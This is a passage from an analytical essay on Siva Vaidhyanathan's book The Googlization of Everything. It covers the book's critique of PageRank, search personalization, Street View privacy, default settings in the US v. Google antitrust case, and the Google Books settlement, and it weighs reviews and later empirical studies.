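# Siva Vaidhyanathan's The Googlization of Everything: its critique of Google's power over information

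## The book and its account of how Google ranks the Web

*The Googlization of Everything (And Why We Should Worry)* is a book by the American media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan about the power Google acquired over what people find, read and know. Vaidhyanathan teaches at the University of Virginia and came to the subject from copyright, the topic of his earlier book *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001). The University of California Press published *The Googlization of Everything* in March 2011 and an updated paperback a year later.

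Before the book appeared, Vaidhyanathan used a version of its title for a March 2007 law review article, *The Googlization of Everything and the Future of Copyright* (2007). That September the Institute for the Future of the Book opened a blog on which he drafted the book in public. In the launch announcement, *the googlization of everything* (2007), he explained that he objected to Google as a "black box" and would have felt like a hypocrite writing a closed book about it. When Scott McLemee (2007) introduced the project at the group blog Crooked Timber, in *The Googlization of Everything*, the commenters argued about Wikipedia until Vaidhyanathan asked whether anyone wanted to discuss his book.

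The word "Googlization" predates the book. Battelle Media's *The "Creeping Googlization" Meme* (2003) credits it to Alex Salkever of *BusinessWeek*, who meant Google's growing dominance over the Web's trade in information. Vaidhyanathan used it more broadly. He told *Publishers Weekly*, whose interviewer assumed he had coined the term, that it refers to how people react to Google's processes and power, such as when towns and businesses change their names to rank higher in searches.

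Vaidhyanathan opens his first chapter by observing that nobody elected Google to run the Web and no state appointed it. The company "stepped into the void" (p. 23) because the Web needed someone to make it dependable and easy to use, and no public body took on the job. He grants that somebody had to do it but doubts that the arrangement is the best one for the future. In the preface he concludes that the public should influence, "even regulate", search systems and so take responsibility for how the Web delivers knowledge (p. xii). Javier de Rivera (2013), who reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, put the thesis more bluntly: work this central to society belongs with public institutions, or at least under rules that protect the public's interest.

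### How PageRank scores a page

When someone types a query, a search engine has to find the pages in its index that match the words and then put them in order. PageRank was Google's original contribution to the ordering. In *The Googlization of Universities*, a draft chapter that he posted to the blog, Vaidhyanathan traces it to citation analysis, the practice of gauging a scholarly article by the later articles that cite it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were working on citation analysis as doctoral students at Stanford when they thought of treating links between Web pages in the same way. A link counts for more if the page it sits on has a high score of its own, so the scores depend on one another and a computer has to work them all out together. In its normalized form the rule is:

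PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p

N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The formula models a reader who clicks links at random. The reader follows one of the links on the current page with probability d, and jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole Web with probability 1 − d. PR(p) is the share of time the reader spends on page p in the long run. The first term comes from the random jumps and is the same for every page. The second comes from links, with each page's score multiplied by d and divided equally among the pages it links to.

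In a Web of four pages, suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and a new page, D, links to A. No page links to D. The computer starts each page with a score of one quarter and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

| Page | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.463 | 0.372 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
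| C | 0.250 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.374 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A scores highest because it receives everything that C and D pass on. C is a close second, with half of A's contribution and all of B's. D drops at once to (1 − 0.85)/4, or 0.0375, the lowest score the formula allows, and stays there. D might be the only accurate page of the four, but the calculation doesn't measure accuracy, and D's score can't rise until another page links to it. If A adds a link to D, D's settled score rises to about 0.153, four times what it was, even though D's text hasn't changed. The owner of D therefore has a strong reason to seek links, which is Googlization in Vaidhyanathan's sense of the word.

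Vaidhyanathan's description of PageRank matches this one, but he combines it with personalization, the changing of results according to a user's location, history or inferred interests. He adds that relevance also depends on the user's search history, and that search companies record location for the same reason. PageRank itself contains no term for the person searching, so page D scores 0.038 for everybody. Personalization comes from other parts of the ranking system. The two need to be treated separately because the evidence on them supports different conclusions.

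### From ranking to governing

Vaidhyanathan writes in *The Googlization of Universities* that "popularity stands in for quality assessment." He doesn't dismiss the method as vulgar, since universities judge scholars in much the same way, and he includes a favourable account of it by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. Other early search engines sold good placement or had their staff decide which sites deserved a listing. In Benkler's account, Google left that editorial judgement to everyone who writes Web pages, treating their links as votes of confidence.

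Vaidhyanathan thinks this picture is too favourable to the company. In his outline of the book, *where is this book going* (2007), he wrote that Google's biases "are built into its algorithms" and that the company, which answers to shareholders, has a stake of its own. His favourite example is Google's handling of pornography. In the Web's early years, he told Publishers Weekly, anyone who typed a common word such as "Asian" or "facial" into a search engine got porn sites. Google pushed them down the list without blocking them. He approves, as presumably most users did, but the company had still decided what people ought to see when their query was ambiguous. He concludes that Google is officially neutral but not neutral in fact. In the book he also points out that Google limits access to sites that spread malicious software and, through its advertising auctions, favours firms whose pages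 load fast and have no flashy animation.

Vaidhyanathan argues that Google governs the Web, and does so rather well. He compares the company to Julius Caesar, who took over a chaotic Rome with wide popular support, and adds that the telecommunication firms and media conglomerates next in line would be less trustworthy. He objects that nobody chose this rule and that most users cannot see it at work. American courts have left it almost unchecked. As Charles Petersen notes in his review, *Search and Destroy* (2011), they have held that Google may rank sites by any criteria it likes, though a sudden change in ranking can ruin a business that depends on search traffic.

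It is less clear than it should be whether Vaidhyanathan thinks Google favours new sites or established ones. The *Publishers Weekly* review that the University of California Press reprints summarises his charge as popularity over accuracy and established sites over new ones. But he told the same magazine in an interview that Google's biases skew toward what is "new, popular, and tech-savvy". Page D shows how counting links puts new sites at a disadvantage, so a preference for novelty would have to come from some other part of the system. A critic who wants regulation needs to know which part produces which bias.

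Google had begun to fit results to the user's location and history, which Vaidhyanathan told Brevy Cannon, of the University of Virginia's news service, was "great for shopping, but not great for learning". Such results can lead someone buying shoes to a nearby shop that stocks styles they have liked before, but someone trying to understand a dispute may need a page they would never have picked. In C-VILLE Weekly's *Google eyes*, he complained that Google filters out things that might surprise people. He went further in an interview excerpted in Free Government Information's *The Googlization of Everything*, saying that one service cannot serve "wisdom and wealth equally well".

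Vaidhyanathan thinks people put up with this partly because of techno-fundamentalism, his name for the belief that technology is the best remedy for every problem, including those technology caused. By 2007 he had noticed the attitude at Google, where engineers saw every ethical difficulty as either a bug to fix or a feature. Users share this faith in technology. Floris Spronk (2011), in *Book Review*, quotes the book's conclusion that people have "blind faith" in Google's ability to solve grand problems with invisible technologies (p. 210). De Rivera thought the critique of techno-fundamentalism was among the best things in the book, and noted that the attitude influences most discussion of innovation, well beyond Google.

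Vaidhyanathan also argues that leaving Google is hard. A Google lawyer, Dana Wagner, liked to say that competition is "a click away". Vaidhyanathan replies that a rival would need server farms on a scale that only Microsoft could match, and that Google learns from its users' searches, so its size improves the product, which draws more users. Petersen was inclined to agree that a monopoly was likely but found the case badly made. He wrote that Vaidhyanathan never sets it out systematically and ignores companies such as Amazon that rent out computing power, which a small firm can use to grow without building server farms.

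Petersen also raised an objection central to the thesis, asking why, if search is a public good and a monopoly in it is nearly inevitable, Vaidhyanathan does not propose a public search engine, or at least a shared index of the Web like the one Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia had suggested. Vaidhyanathan saves his public alternative mostly for digitizing books. The reviewer in the Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2011), writing from the opposite political side, asked what "other authority" should have filled the void. Neither critic shows that Google's rule is harmless, but both are right that the book is much less definite about who should govern search than about who should not.

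### Google Scholar

The most detailed example is Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work that Google released in 2004 after persuading hundreds of suppliers of electronic scholarship to open their indexes to its crawlers. In *The Googlization of Universities*, Vaidhyanathan credits the service with searching biophysics, law and literature together, and with helping people outside universities find research they would otherwise never have seen. Librarians complained, however, that Google would not explain the ranking beyond a short statement that it weighs the text, the author, the publication and the number of citations. Coverage was also uneven. One study he cites found the service almost a year behind PubMed, the leading index of medical research, and German work in the social sciences was poorly covered.

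Vaidhyanathan's deeper objection is to counting citations at all. Scientists cite one another's articles densely, while much of the best work in the humanities appears in books, so the count favours science and technology. It also treats all citations alike, though scholars may cite a paper heavily because it is the foundation of a field or because they think it is wrong. When he searched for "human genome project", the first page showed articles about the project by its famous names and none of the science done with the genome data. The ranking can also affect careers if universities start to use a scholar's position in Google Scholar as a measure of impact when deciding whom to employ.

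The evidence on readers is more mixed, as he acknowledges. In British surveys, 45 percent of students named Google as their first choice for searching and 10 percent named the library catalogue, but at St. Mary's College in California only about one student in ten began research with Yahoo or Google. According to a 2008 study in *Science* that he also cites, scientists referred to fewer and newer sources as journals went online between 1998 and 2005. That study concerned online journals in general. He infers that Google makes the narrowing worse, which is plausible given how the ranking works, but he offers no measurement of the effect.

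### Do people see different results?

Vaidhyanathan objects to personalization on political grounds. He wants the Web to serve as a global public sphere, an idea drawn from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, where people from different countries can argue about the same things. De Rivera explains that this common space cannot form if Google adapts its results to each user's location and habits. De Rivera links this concern to the "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser introduced in a book published the same year to describe results that keep confirming what a user already thinks.

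In 2013, Hannak and colleagues devised the basic test for measuring how much personalization changes search results. It runs the same query from a real person's account and from a fresh profile with no history, then compares the results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) reports that personalization accounted for differences in 11.7% of results for 200 Google users and 15.8% for 100 users of Microsoft's Bing, with wide variation from query to query. In Germany, volunteers installed a browser plug-in that ran set searches for politicians and parties. From these searches, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see*, calculated that personalization could explain fewer than two in ten results for a politician's name and at most four in ten for a party's. These are upper limits, since other causes also make results differ. Google's rival DuckDuckGo, however, accused it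 of creating filter bubbles after a 2018 test in which 87 American adults searched for topics such as gun control at the same moment. Google replied that search personalization is mostly a myth, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*.

The largest body of data comes from Australia. *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in that nearly 1,000 people installed in 2021 and 2022. Over ten months it collected 4.85 million pages of results from Google's search, news and video services and from YouTube. The researchers scored the similarity of two users' lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same links in the same order). For "Scott Morrison", then the prime minister, the score averaged 0.91 in October 2021, and breaking news caused some of the dips.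 Personalization appeared in narrow and fairly sensible cases, such as a search for "vaccine" that returned nearby vaccination centres.

Bruns and colleagues consider the filter-bubble thesis "thoroughly disproven", but their study's design doesn't quite support that conclusion. The plug-in's searches were saved in the volunteers' search histories, so for ethical reasons the team used bland, generic terms and left out conspiracy theories and anti-vaccination material, where one would most expect problems.

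In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used software bots instead of people to study how search results vary on a contentious subject, the Israel-Palestine conflict. They gave the bots internet addresses in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, then added the local browser language, and finally a browsing history, which each bot built by visiting 20 news pages about either the conflict or topics such as films and recipes. The bots ran 27 queries about the conflict and 27 ordinary ones (such as "how to tie a tie") on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo; those with a history ran only ten of each set. Results varied more than earlier researchers had found, and more for the conflict than for ordinary topics. Location affected the results a good deal. Browsing history also affected them, more so on Google and DuckDuckGo, which say they do not use it, than on Yahoo, which says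 it does.

The study covers only one topic, and a bot that has read 20 articles is a poor substitute for a real person. Damião and colleagues also distinguish personalization, which follows an individual's profile, from customization by place or language, which covers much of what they found. That distinction is a serious problem for Pariser's argument, because an Israeli and a Brazilian who get different results are not each in a private bubble. It does less to answer Vaidhyanathan's criticism of Google, because he was worried about a *global* public sphere, and customization by country still divides readers.

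Users also contribute to the division. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Affirmation*, asked undergraduates at one university to look for information on the legality of abortion. Students on opposite sides used different search terms, and Google returned results that matched their existing attitudes. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the researchers removed personalization. Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* summarises a study in *Nature* which found that Google showed Democrats and Republicans results that differed little in ideology, and that users' own choices did more to determine which partisan news they engaged with.

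Vaidhyanathan therefore overestimated how much Google would vary its results for identical queries from within one country. The earliest of these measurements dates from two years after his book, so he may have been closer to right about the Google of 2011. But the Australian figures do not weaken his other charge. If almost everyone who searches for a prime minister's name gets the same links in the same order, one company determines what they see first, and a page in D's position is hard to find across the whole country. Damião and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small changes in ranking that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20%.

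### The reviews

The trade press liked the book. *Library Journal* "strongly recommended" it, and its reviewer found Vaidhyanathan less pessimistic than other critics of the Web. *Kirkus Reviews*, in a review that the University of California Press quotes, called it an urgent reminder of dangers in plain sight. Ron Kaplan's review found "a whiff of paranoia" in the book but saw merit in its argument. The book won a communication policy research award from the McGannon Center in 2012.

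Reviewers who wanted theory were less enthusiastic. Christopher Parsons' *Review of The Googlization of Everything* calls the book "challenging, if flawed". Parsons thought that Vaidhyanathan made a good case for keeping regulation available and explained Google's products and processes well, but that readers would learn a lot about the company without gaining the means to explain what it showed about technology and society.

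George Ritzer, the sociologist who wrote *The McDonaldization of Society*, was harsher. Cyborgology's *Ritzer on Vaidhyanathan's The Googlization of Everything* (2011) prints part of a conference address in which he called the book "largely atheoretical" and superficial, a trade book under a university press's imprint. He also objected that its analysis is "centered", treating a single company as the embodiment of everything good and bad about the internet. Ritzer had a personal stake, since he thought the title was close to a rip-off of his own, and his complaint that Vaidhyanathan neglects postmodern thinkers will matter little to most readers interested in search engines. His objection to the focus on one company is stronger. Vaidhyanathan himself writes that Yahoo and Google work in much the same way and that neither gives consistently better results, and he knows that academics used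 citations to rank work before search companies did. Some of what he calls Googlization would have happened even if another firm had taken Google's place. Cyborgology's editors invited Vaidhyanathan on Twitter to answer Ritzer, and reported that they had so far received "no real response".

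## Data collection, default settings and "infrastructural imperialism"

Google's search engine is free to use, but Vaidhyanathan wants people to think about what they give the company in return. He told Publishers Weekly that "we are not Google's customers, we are its product", and that the customers are the advertisers. He doesn't claim this idea is new. A television network that broadcasts football sells its viewers' attention to Ford and Budweiser, and everyone understands that this is why the game is free. But the network knows little about any one viewer, whereas Google mines each user's "preferences, prejudices, and predilections" and can place small, cheap, closely targeted advertisements billions of times a day. Eric Schmidt, who then ran the company, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010 that "we know roughly who you are", a remark that de Rivera quotes from the book (p. 200). Calling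 users the "product" is imprecise, since advertisers buy a chance to reach them and Google keeps the records.

In an extract printed in Publishers Weekly, Vaidhyanathan says Google complicates people's control over information about themselves in three ways. It collects information from them as they use its services. It copies trivial or harmful material about them from scattered parts of the internet and makes it available. And it photographs public places, which can expose a private or embarrassing moment to strangers or, sometimes worse, to loved ones. Google offers to remove troubling material, but he argues that it designed the system for "maximum collection, maximum exposure". Only the first practice requires a person to use Google, so someone who has never opened an account can still appear in a search result or a photograph, and has no settings to adjust.

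### The cryptopticon

Vaidhyanathan's word for this kind of surveillance, "cryptopticon", plays on the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Its cells surround a central tower, and the inmates can't tell whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. The design works only if they know about the tower. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon a model of how modern institutions discipline people.

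De Rivera explains that the cryptopticon hides the means of observation, so people feel free to express themselves and produce more reliable data. A prison guard wants inmates to feel watched, but an advertising company learns more from people who have forgotten they are being recorded. Someone who suspects that an employer can see their searches, for example, may not type in the name of an illness. Google also records people on other websites that install services such as Google Analytics and AdSense.

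Google's data collection was only partly hidden. By 2009 the company offered a "dashboard" that summarised the data it stored about an account holder. Vaidhyanathan claims that people can manage their profile only if they understand how the system works, and know "that there is a system at all".

### Street View

Vaidhyanathan's main example is Street View, the part of Google Maps that shows photographs taken from the road. It shows more plainly than a search log that individuals have to protect their own privacy, although it is an odd choice for a theory of hidden surveillance, because the cars are easy to spot and anyone can look at the pictures.

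Vaidhyanathan described how Google Street View worked in *"Street View" and the politics of pervasive surveillance*, a draft he posted to his blog in March 2009. Cars with cameras on their roofs drove through every street in a city, and Google published the results. Anyone who found an image troubling could report it, and Google would remove or blur it. To object, a person had to know that the service existed, find the picture and learn how to complain.

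When Google launched Street View in New York, San Francisco and a few other American cities in May 2007, many commentators called it invasive. The complaints faded within weeks. Aaron and Christine Boring, a Pittsburgh couple whose house stood well back from the road, sued for $25,000 in 2008. According to Vaidhyanathan, the judge dismissed their claims because they had never asked Google to remove the images. If that was the reason, the court expected householders to use a company's complaints procedure before suing.

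He also asked his readers what they used Street View for, and reported the answers fairly. They looked over homes they might move to and checked the parking. The novelist Cory Doctorow used it to refresh his memory of a San Francisco street while writing abroad. David de la Peña, an architect in California, used it to study porches, street trees and power poles without taking hundreds of photographs. But when he visited one site with a camera, eight neighbours came up to ask what he was doing, which they could not have done with a passing Google car, and he learned more from them than from any picture.

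Google launched Street View in Britain in March 2009. Its British traffic rose 41 percent on the first day, and thousands of people asked it to remove pictures of their homes or businesses. Bloggers copied embarrassing pictures, including one of a man vomiting outside a pub and one of a naked child playing in a park. Google quickly deleted the originals, but the copies stayed on the Web, where Google's image search could find them. This is Vaidhyanathan's best evidence against removal on request, because people can copy and spread a picture before Google removes it, even when Google responds promptly.

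The draft was less reliable on Google's honesty. In it, Vaidhyanathan accused the company of falsely claiming that its software blurred 99.9 percent of faces and licence plates. Ed Parsons, the Google technologist quoted in the newspapers, replied under the post that they had misreported him. He had meant that fewer than 0.1 percent of images needed removing or changing for privacy reasons. Vaidhyanathan accepted the correction. Another reader warned him that he had relied too heavily on the British press, and doubted a police denial that the draft used against Google. Parsons's figure is also limited evidence, because it counts the images that Google had to change, and people who don't know they are in a picture don't complain about it.

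Blurring a face does not always conceal a person's identity. In a 2009 talk reported by the Institute of Network Cultures, Vaidhyanathan pointed out that he is bald, very heavy and more than two metres tall, and used to walk a spotted dog that everyone in his New York neighbourhood knew. If a Google car had photographed him outside one of the area's illegal gambling houses, his neighbours would still have recognised him with his face blurred.

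Vaidhyanathan told the same audience that the strongest reaction had come from Japan, where Google was going to scrap its images and photograph the country again. He said that residents in the older parts of Tokyo look after the street in front of their house and regard it as an extension of the home, so a camera on the public road could still intrude. On the morning of the talk, the Swiss authorities had announced that they would take Google to court for failing to meet their privacy demands. Vaidhyanathan concluded that "the game is over for Google". This was premature, and it seems inconsistent with his own draft, which said that the British uproar did the company no lasting damage.

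### Exporting a rule

In an earlier talk, Vaidhyanathan called Google's behaviour "protocol imperialism". By 2011, when he spoke at the University of Maryland, he was calling it "infrastructural imperialism", meaning the spread of a company's values through the design and default settings of its services. The abstract for the Maryland talk, MITH's *The Googlization of Surveillance*, describes a company that proclaims its cultural sensitivity while applying a "one-size-fits-all" model of privacy, with defaults always set to its own advantage.

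Older theories of cultural imperialism focused mostly on content, holding that a dominant country spreads its values by selling its films, television and news abroad. Vaidhyanathan doesn't think Google is particularly American, and notes that it had a larger share of searches in Western Europe than in the United States. Street View in Tokyo shows only Tokyo, but it brings with it a rule that Google may publish whatever its cameras photograph from the road unless somebody objects. Schmidt joked that Google is no different in other countries because people there care about Britney Spears too. Even if he was right, a shared taste in singers doesn't show how people feel about the street outside their door.

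De Rivera also applies the concept to the recording of searches for advertising and to YouTube's freedom from responsibility for what its users upload. He adds that Google may adapt a service if enough people complain, but that in the long run the public comes to see its practices as normal. This makes the theory hard to test, because a country that accepts Street View confirms it, while one that resists can be treated as an exception that will eventually come to accept it. The American reaction fits the theory reasonably well, but it also fits a simpler account in which people worried about the service, saw little harm from it and found it useful.

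### Opting out and leaving

Google defends most of these practices by saying that people can opt out. Vaidhyanathan admits that they can, and that nobody has to use Google, but writes that "such choices mean very little" when the design favours the company over its users (p. 84). Late in the same chapter he explains, "Settings only help you if you know enough to care about them" (pp. 113-4). Google can satisfy people by offering a choice that few of them will ever make. In the 2009 talk he put the problem in terms of class, telling a conference of media researchers that they belonged to a "techno-cosmopolitan elite" and were unlikely to come to harm. He worried about people less familiar with the technology, who would not know that they had a record to clean up.

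Vaidhyanathan also argues that users who leave Google altogether get a worse service, because they lose the integration of its products with one another (p. 19). Boulton (2011), in *"Googlization of Everything" Good Primer for Antitrust Authorities*, described the same problem from his own experience. He used about a dozen Google services and felt that removing one would "topple the house of cards", a condition he called "virtual lock-in". He didn't much mind Google having his data, and he stayed because leaving was a nuisance.

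### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer, who reviewed the book for the Technology Liberation Front, found this critique insulting. He thinks people use Google because it gives them what they want, and that Vaidhyanathan treats this as a fault. He quotes the book's warning that faith in Google "increases our appetite for goods, services, information, amusement, distraction, and efficiency" (p. 55), and asks what limit anyone should set on those appetites and who would enforce it. He calls the argument a Marxist story of false consciousness, in which consumers are "ignorant sheep" whose choices don't count because a professor has judged them empty. Vaidhyanathan writes that real freedom means control over the conditions of one's life (p. 89). Thierer replies that the book never shows how Google took that control away, and adds that such critics underestimate how well people adapt to new technology.

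Some of Thierer's criticism is right. The book doesn't explain how to tell a real choice from an empty one, so a critic can dismiss any choice he dislikes. Its complaint about appetites is moralising, and would apply equally to a good public library. Thierer's charge of elitism also has some basis on pages 113-4, where Vaidhyanathan contrasts the technically sophisticated with "the vast majority".

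But Vaidhyanathan doesn't call people stupid in the passage. He writes "we" through most of it, and he told Publishers Weekly that the critical faults in his story "are ours". A busy and intelligent person can leave a setting alone for years. Neither man had the data to show whether that person would have chosen the same setting if asked.

### An experiment with search engines

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They required some participants to choose a search engine and helped them change the setting. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group chose Microsoft's Bing. This result strongly supports Thierer, because if Google owed its position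 mainly to the bother of changing a setting, many more people should have switched when they had help.

The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 percent switched, and a third of those kept using Bing after the payment ended. Two thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. So many people who preferred Google were comparing it with a product they hardly knew.

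Another group was offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and heard nothing more about it. Those who accepted still made 60 percent of their searches on Bing after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38 percent of the remaining Bing users said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. This closely matches what Vaidhyanathan says about defaults, though here Microsoft benefited.

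The evidence gives less support to Vaidhyanathan's argument about integration. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median user of Chrome, Google's browser, would want $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks. Having Google's search alongside its other services can therefore be worth at most $3.20 to that user over those two weeks. Users would presumably want much more to give up Gmail and Maps as well, but they don't have to do that to change search engines.

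From these results the researchers built a model of the American desktop market and used it to predict the effect of several policies:

| Policy | Change in Bing's market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | up 1.3 points | modest gain |
| Bing becomes the default on every browser | up 39 points | loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | up 15 points | almost none |

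Making Bing the default everywhere would switch far more people to Bing than a choice screen would, but it would leave many of them with an engine they like less. Letting people try Bing before they choose avoids most of that harm. Thierer's confidence in consumers therefore looks better founded when they have used the alternative.

The sample was richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and the experiment left out phones, where changing the default may be harder. Several of the researchers have worked for Google or Microsoft. A larger limitation for Vaidhyanathan's argument is that the experiment tested people's choice of search engine but not whether they would keep Google's privacy settings if they had to choose them. His argument depends at least as much on the privacy settings.

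### United States v. Google

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over its payments for default placement. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google "is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." He summarised the findings in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025). For more than a decade Google had paid browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. The contracts kept rivals from gathering the queries they needed to improve, and let Google earn monopoly profits on its text advertisements without fear of losing its place. Allcott and colleagues cite the 2024 ruling's figure of $26 billion a year for the payments and its finding, based on Google's internal experiments, that a significant drop in the quality of Google's search results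 would cost the company little revenue.

The ruling supports Vaidhyanathan's view that defaults are powerful, since Google would be unlikely to spend $26 billion a year on default settings that users readily changed. It does not endorse his wider theory. He wrote mainly about defaults that Google sets in its own services, while the contracts concerned defaults that it bought from other companies. Mehta was deciding whether Google had shut out its competitors, not whether its design carries a set of values or treats privacy properly.

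In the September 2025 opinion, Mehta barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. He also ordered the company to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. The judgment runs for six years. But he let Google keep paying for default placement, because a ban would hurt the companies it pays, and he declined to make it sell Chrome. He rejected choice screens as unproven, which is consistent with the experiment, and refused to make Google fund a national public education campaign. In a second opinion that December, he limited default contracts to one year.

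Data sharing may ease Vaidhyanathan's worry about Google's dominance, but it conflicts with his worry about privacy because it gives more companies information about users' behaviour. Those companies must meet security standards and submit to regular privacy audits. The benefit to competition may also be small. Allcott and colleagues estimate that with Google's data, the share of Bing's results that users click would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, though they present this estimate more tentatively than the rest of their work.

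Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported the government's appeal in February. Google is making a legal version of Thierer's argument. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company told the court that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience. It also gave a financial reason, that the deals would earn those two companies the most advertising revenue. The states want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." When the US Department of Justice filed its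 final brief on October 21, 2026, the court had not scheduled oral argument. Law360 reported that the department and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9.

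## Google Books and the proposed Human Knowledge Project

Google announced in late 2004 that it would copy millions of books from the New York Public Library and the libraries of Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the University of Michigan. De Rivera thought this project worried Vaidhyanathan more than anything else in the book. It is also the best test of his claim that Google took over work that public institutions had left undone, because libraries had collected and catalogued books for centuries, often with public money. It is less certain which public body should have organised the Web.

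### How Google copied the books

According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (Second Circuit, 2015), libraries chose books and lent them to Google, which scanned every page, turned the images into machine-readable text and indexed the words. Each library could then download a copy of the images and text. Google did not ask authors or publishers for permission, though from 2005 it let them withdraw a book from display. By 2015 it had copied more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print.

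Anyone could search the whole collection for free. Google showed the full text of books in the public domain. For a book in copyright, it divided each page into eight horizontal strips, or "snippets", and displayed at most three that contained the search term. Repeating the search brought up the same three. To stop people from piecing a book together with different search terms, Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted.

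In *A Risky Gamble With Google*, an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Vaidhyanathan (2005) said he was "thrilled and dazzled" by what a machine for searching the full text of books could do. A researcher could use it to find that a biography of the chess champion Bobby Fischer mentions Karl Rove, George W. Bush's adviser, which a library catalogue would never show. Vaidhyanathan wanted libraries to build the service themselves.

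### Public failure

Vaidhyanathan calls what went wrong "public failure". Market failure occurs when markets don't supply something people need. In the draft chapter on his blog, The Googlization of Everything, he describes the reverse, in which the state withdraws its commitment to a public good and "an ambitious firm" takes over the service and turns it into a market advantage. The damage can last because, in a line from the book quoted in teaching notes on the CUNY Academic Commons, "public institutions are relieved of pressure to perform their tasks well" (p. 6).

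Book scanning fits this definition imperfectly. Public support for universities had fallen, as he says, but libraries had no mass digitization program to abandon. They had run small scanning projects since the 1980s, and the Open Content Alliance, a non-profit rival to Google's project, was copying tens of thousands of volumes a year, but libraries had never attempted anything on Google's scale. Vaidhyanathan came closer to this explanation in a March 2011 talk reported by the Library of Congress (2011), blaming politics but also "a poverty of ambition and gumption" in public institutions.

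### The 2008 settlement

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued Google in September 2005, and a group of large publishers sued soon afterwards. In October 2008 the parties announced a settlement. It needed a judge's approval because the authors had brought a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

Under its settlement with publishers, Google would pay $125 million, much of it to set up a non-profit registry that would trace rights holders and pass on their royalties. Google could sell online access to books that were in copyright but out of print unless the rights holder objected, and could sell subscriptions to universities. Public libraries would each get one free terminal. Rights holders would receive 63 percent of the revenue, according to NISO's *Google and publishers reach settlement on Google Books project* (2008), leaving 37 percent for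 Google.

Vaidhyanathan learned of the deal the day after a royalty statement credited him with five cents from Google Book Search. His first response, on his blog The Googlization of Everything, was warmer than the book would suggest. He wrote "bravo" and praised the "masterful lawyering" on both sides. He thought the US Copyright Office should have built the registry years earlier, and he was relieved that there would be no court ruling against fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But he also asked whether the deal broke antitrust law and what would happen to readers' privacy, and he ended the post with "I think we can do better."

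By 2009 he was describing the result as a "virtual monopoly" on the electronic sale of these books. Because the case was a class action, the settlement would bind every rights holder who did not opt out, including the owners of "orphan works", whom nobody can trace. Google would gain a licence from people who had never agreed to one. The registry could not offer a competitor the same terms because it would first have to acquire the rights from each owner individually, as EFF, a digital-rights group, explained in October 2008.

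Google Books also raised privacy concerns. EFF noted that people would have to log in to Google to read the books they had bought, so the company could record which pages they read and for how long. EPIC's *Google Books Settlement and Privacy* found no meaningful protection for readers in the agreement. Vaidhyanathan had already written in 2005 that he knew librarians who would rather go to jail than reveal what he had borrowed, and that he doubted Google's employees would.

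Vaidhyanathan blamed the universities more than Google. He told Publishers Weekly that they had spent fortunes on their collections and catalogue records and then handed them over for a profit-making venture, which he called "corporate welfare". This exaggerates what they gave up, since each library kept its books and received a digital copy. Harvard did spend $1.9 million processing the 850,000 public-domain books it supplied, or a little over two dollars a book, according to the New York Review of Books. Under the settlement, libraries would then have had to pay a subscription for digital access.

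Vaidhyanathan also thought it absurd that a few large organisations should make information policy by settling a lawsuit. *Responding to One of Darnton's Three Jeremiads* (2011), a reply to the Harvard librarian Robert Darnton on the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, argued instead that private litigation is exactly the way to settle copyright challenges. That is reasonable if the question is whether Google had infringed anyone's copyright, but the settlement also arranged the future sale of millions of books whose owners had taken no part in the case.

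### The debate with Paul Courant

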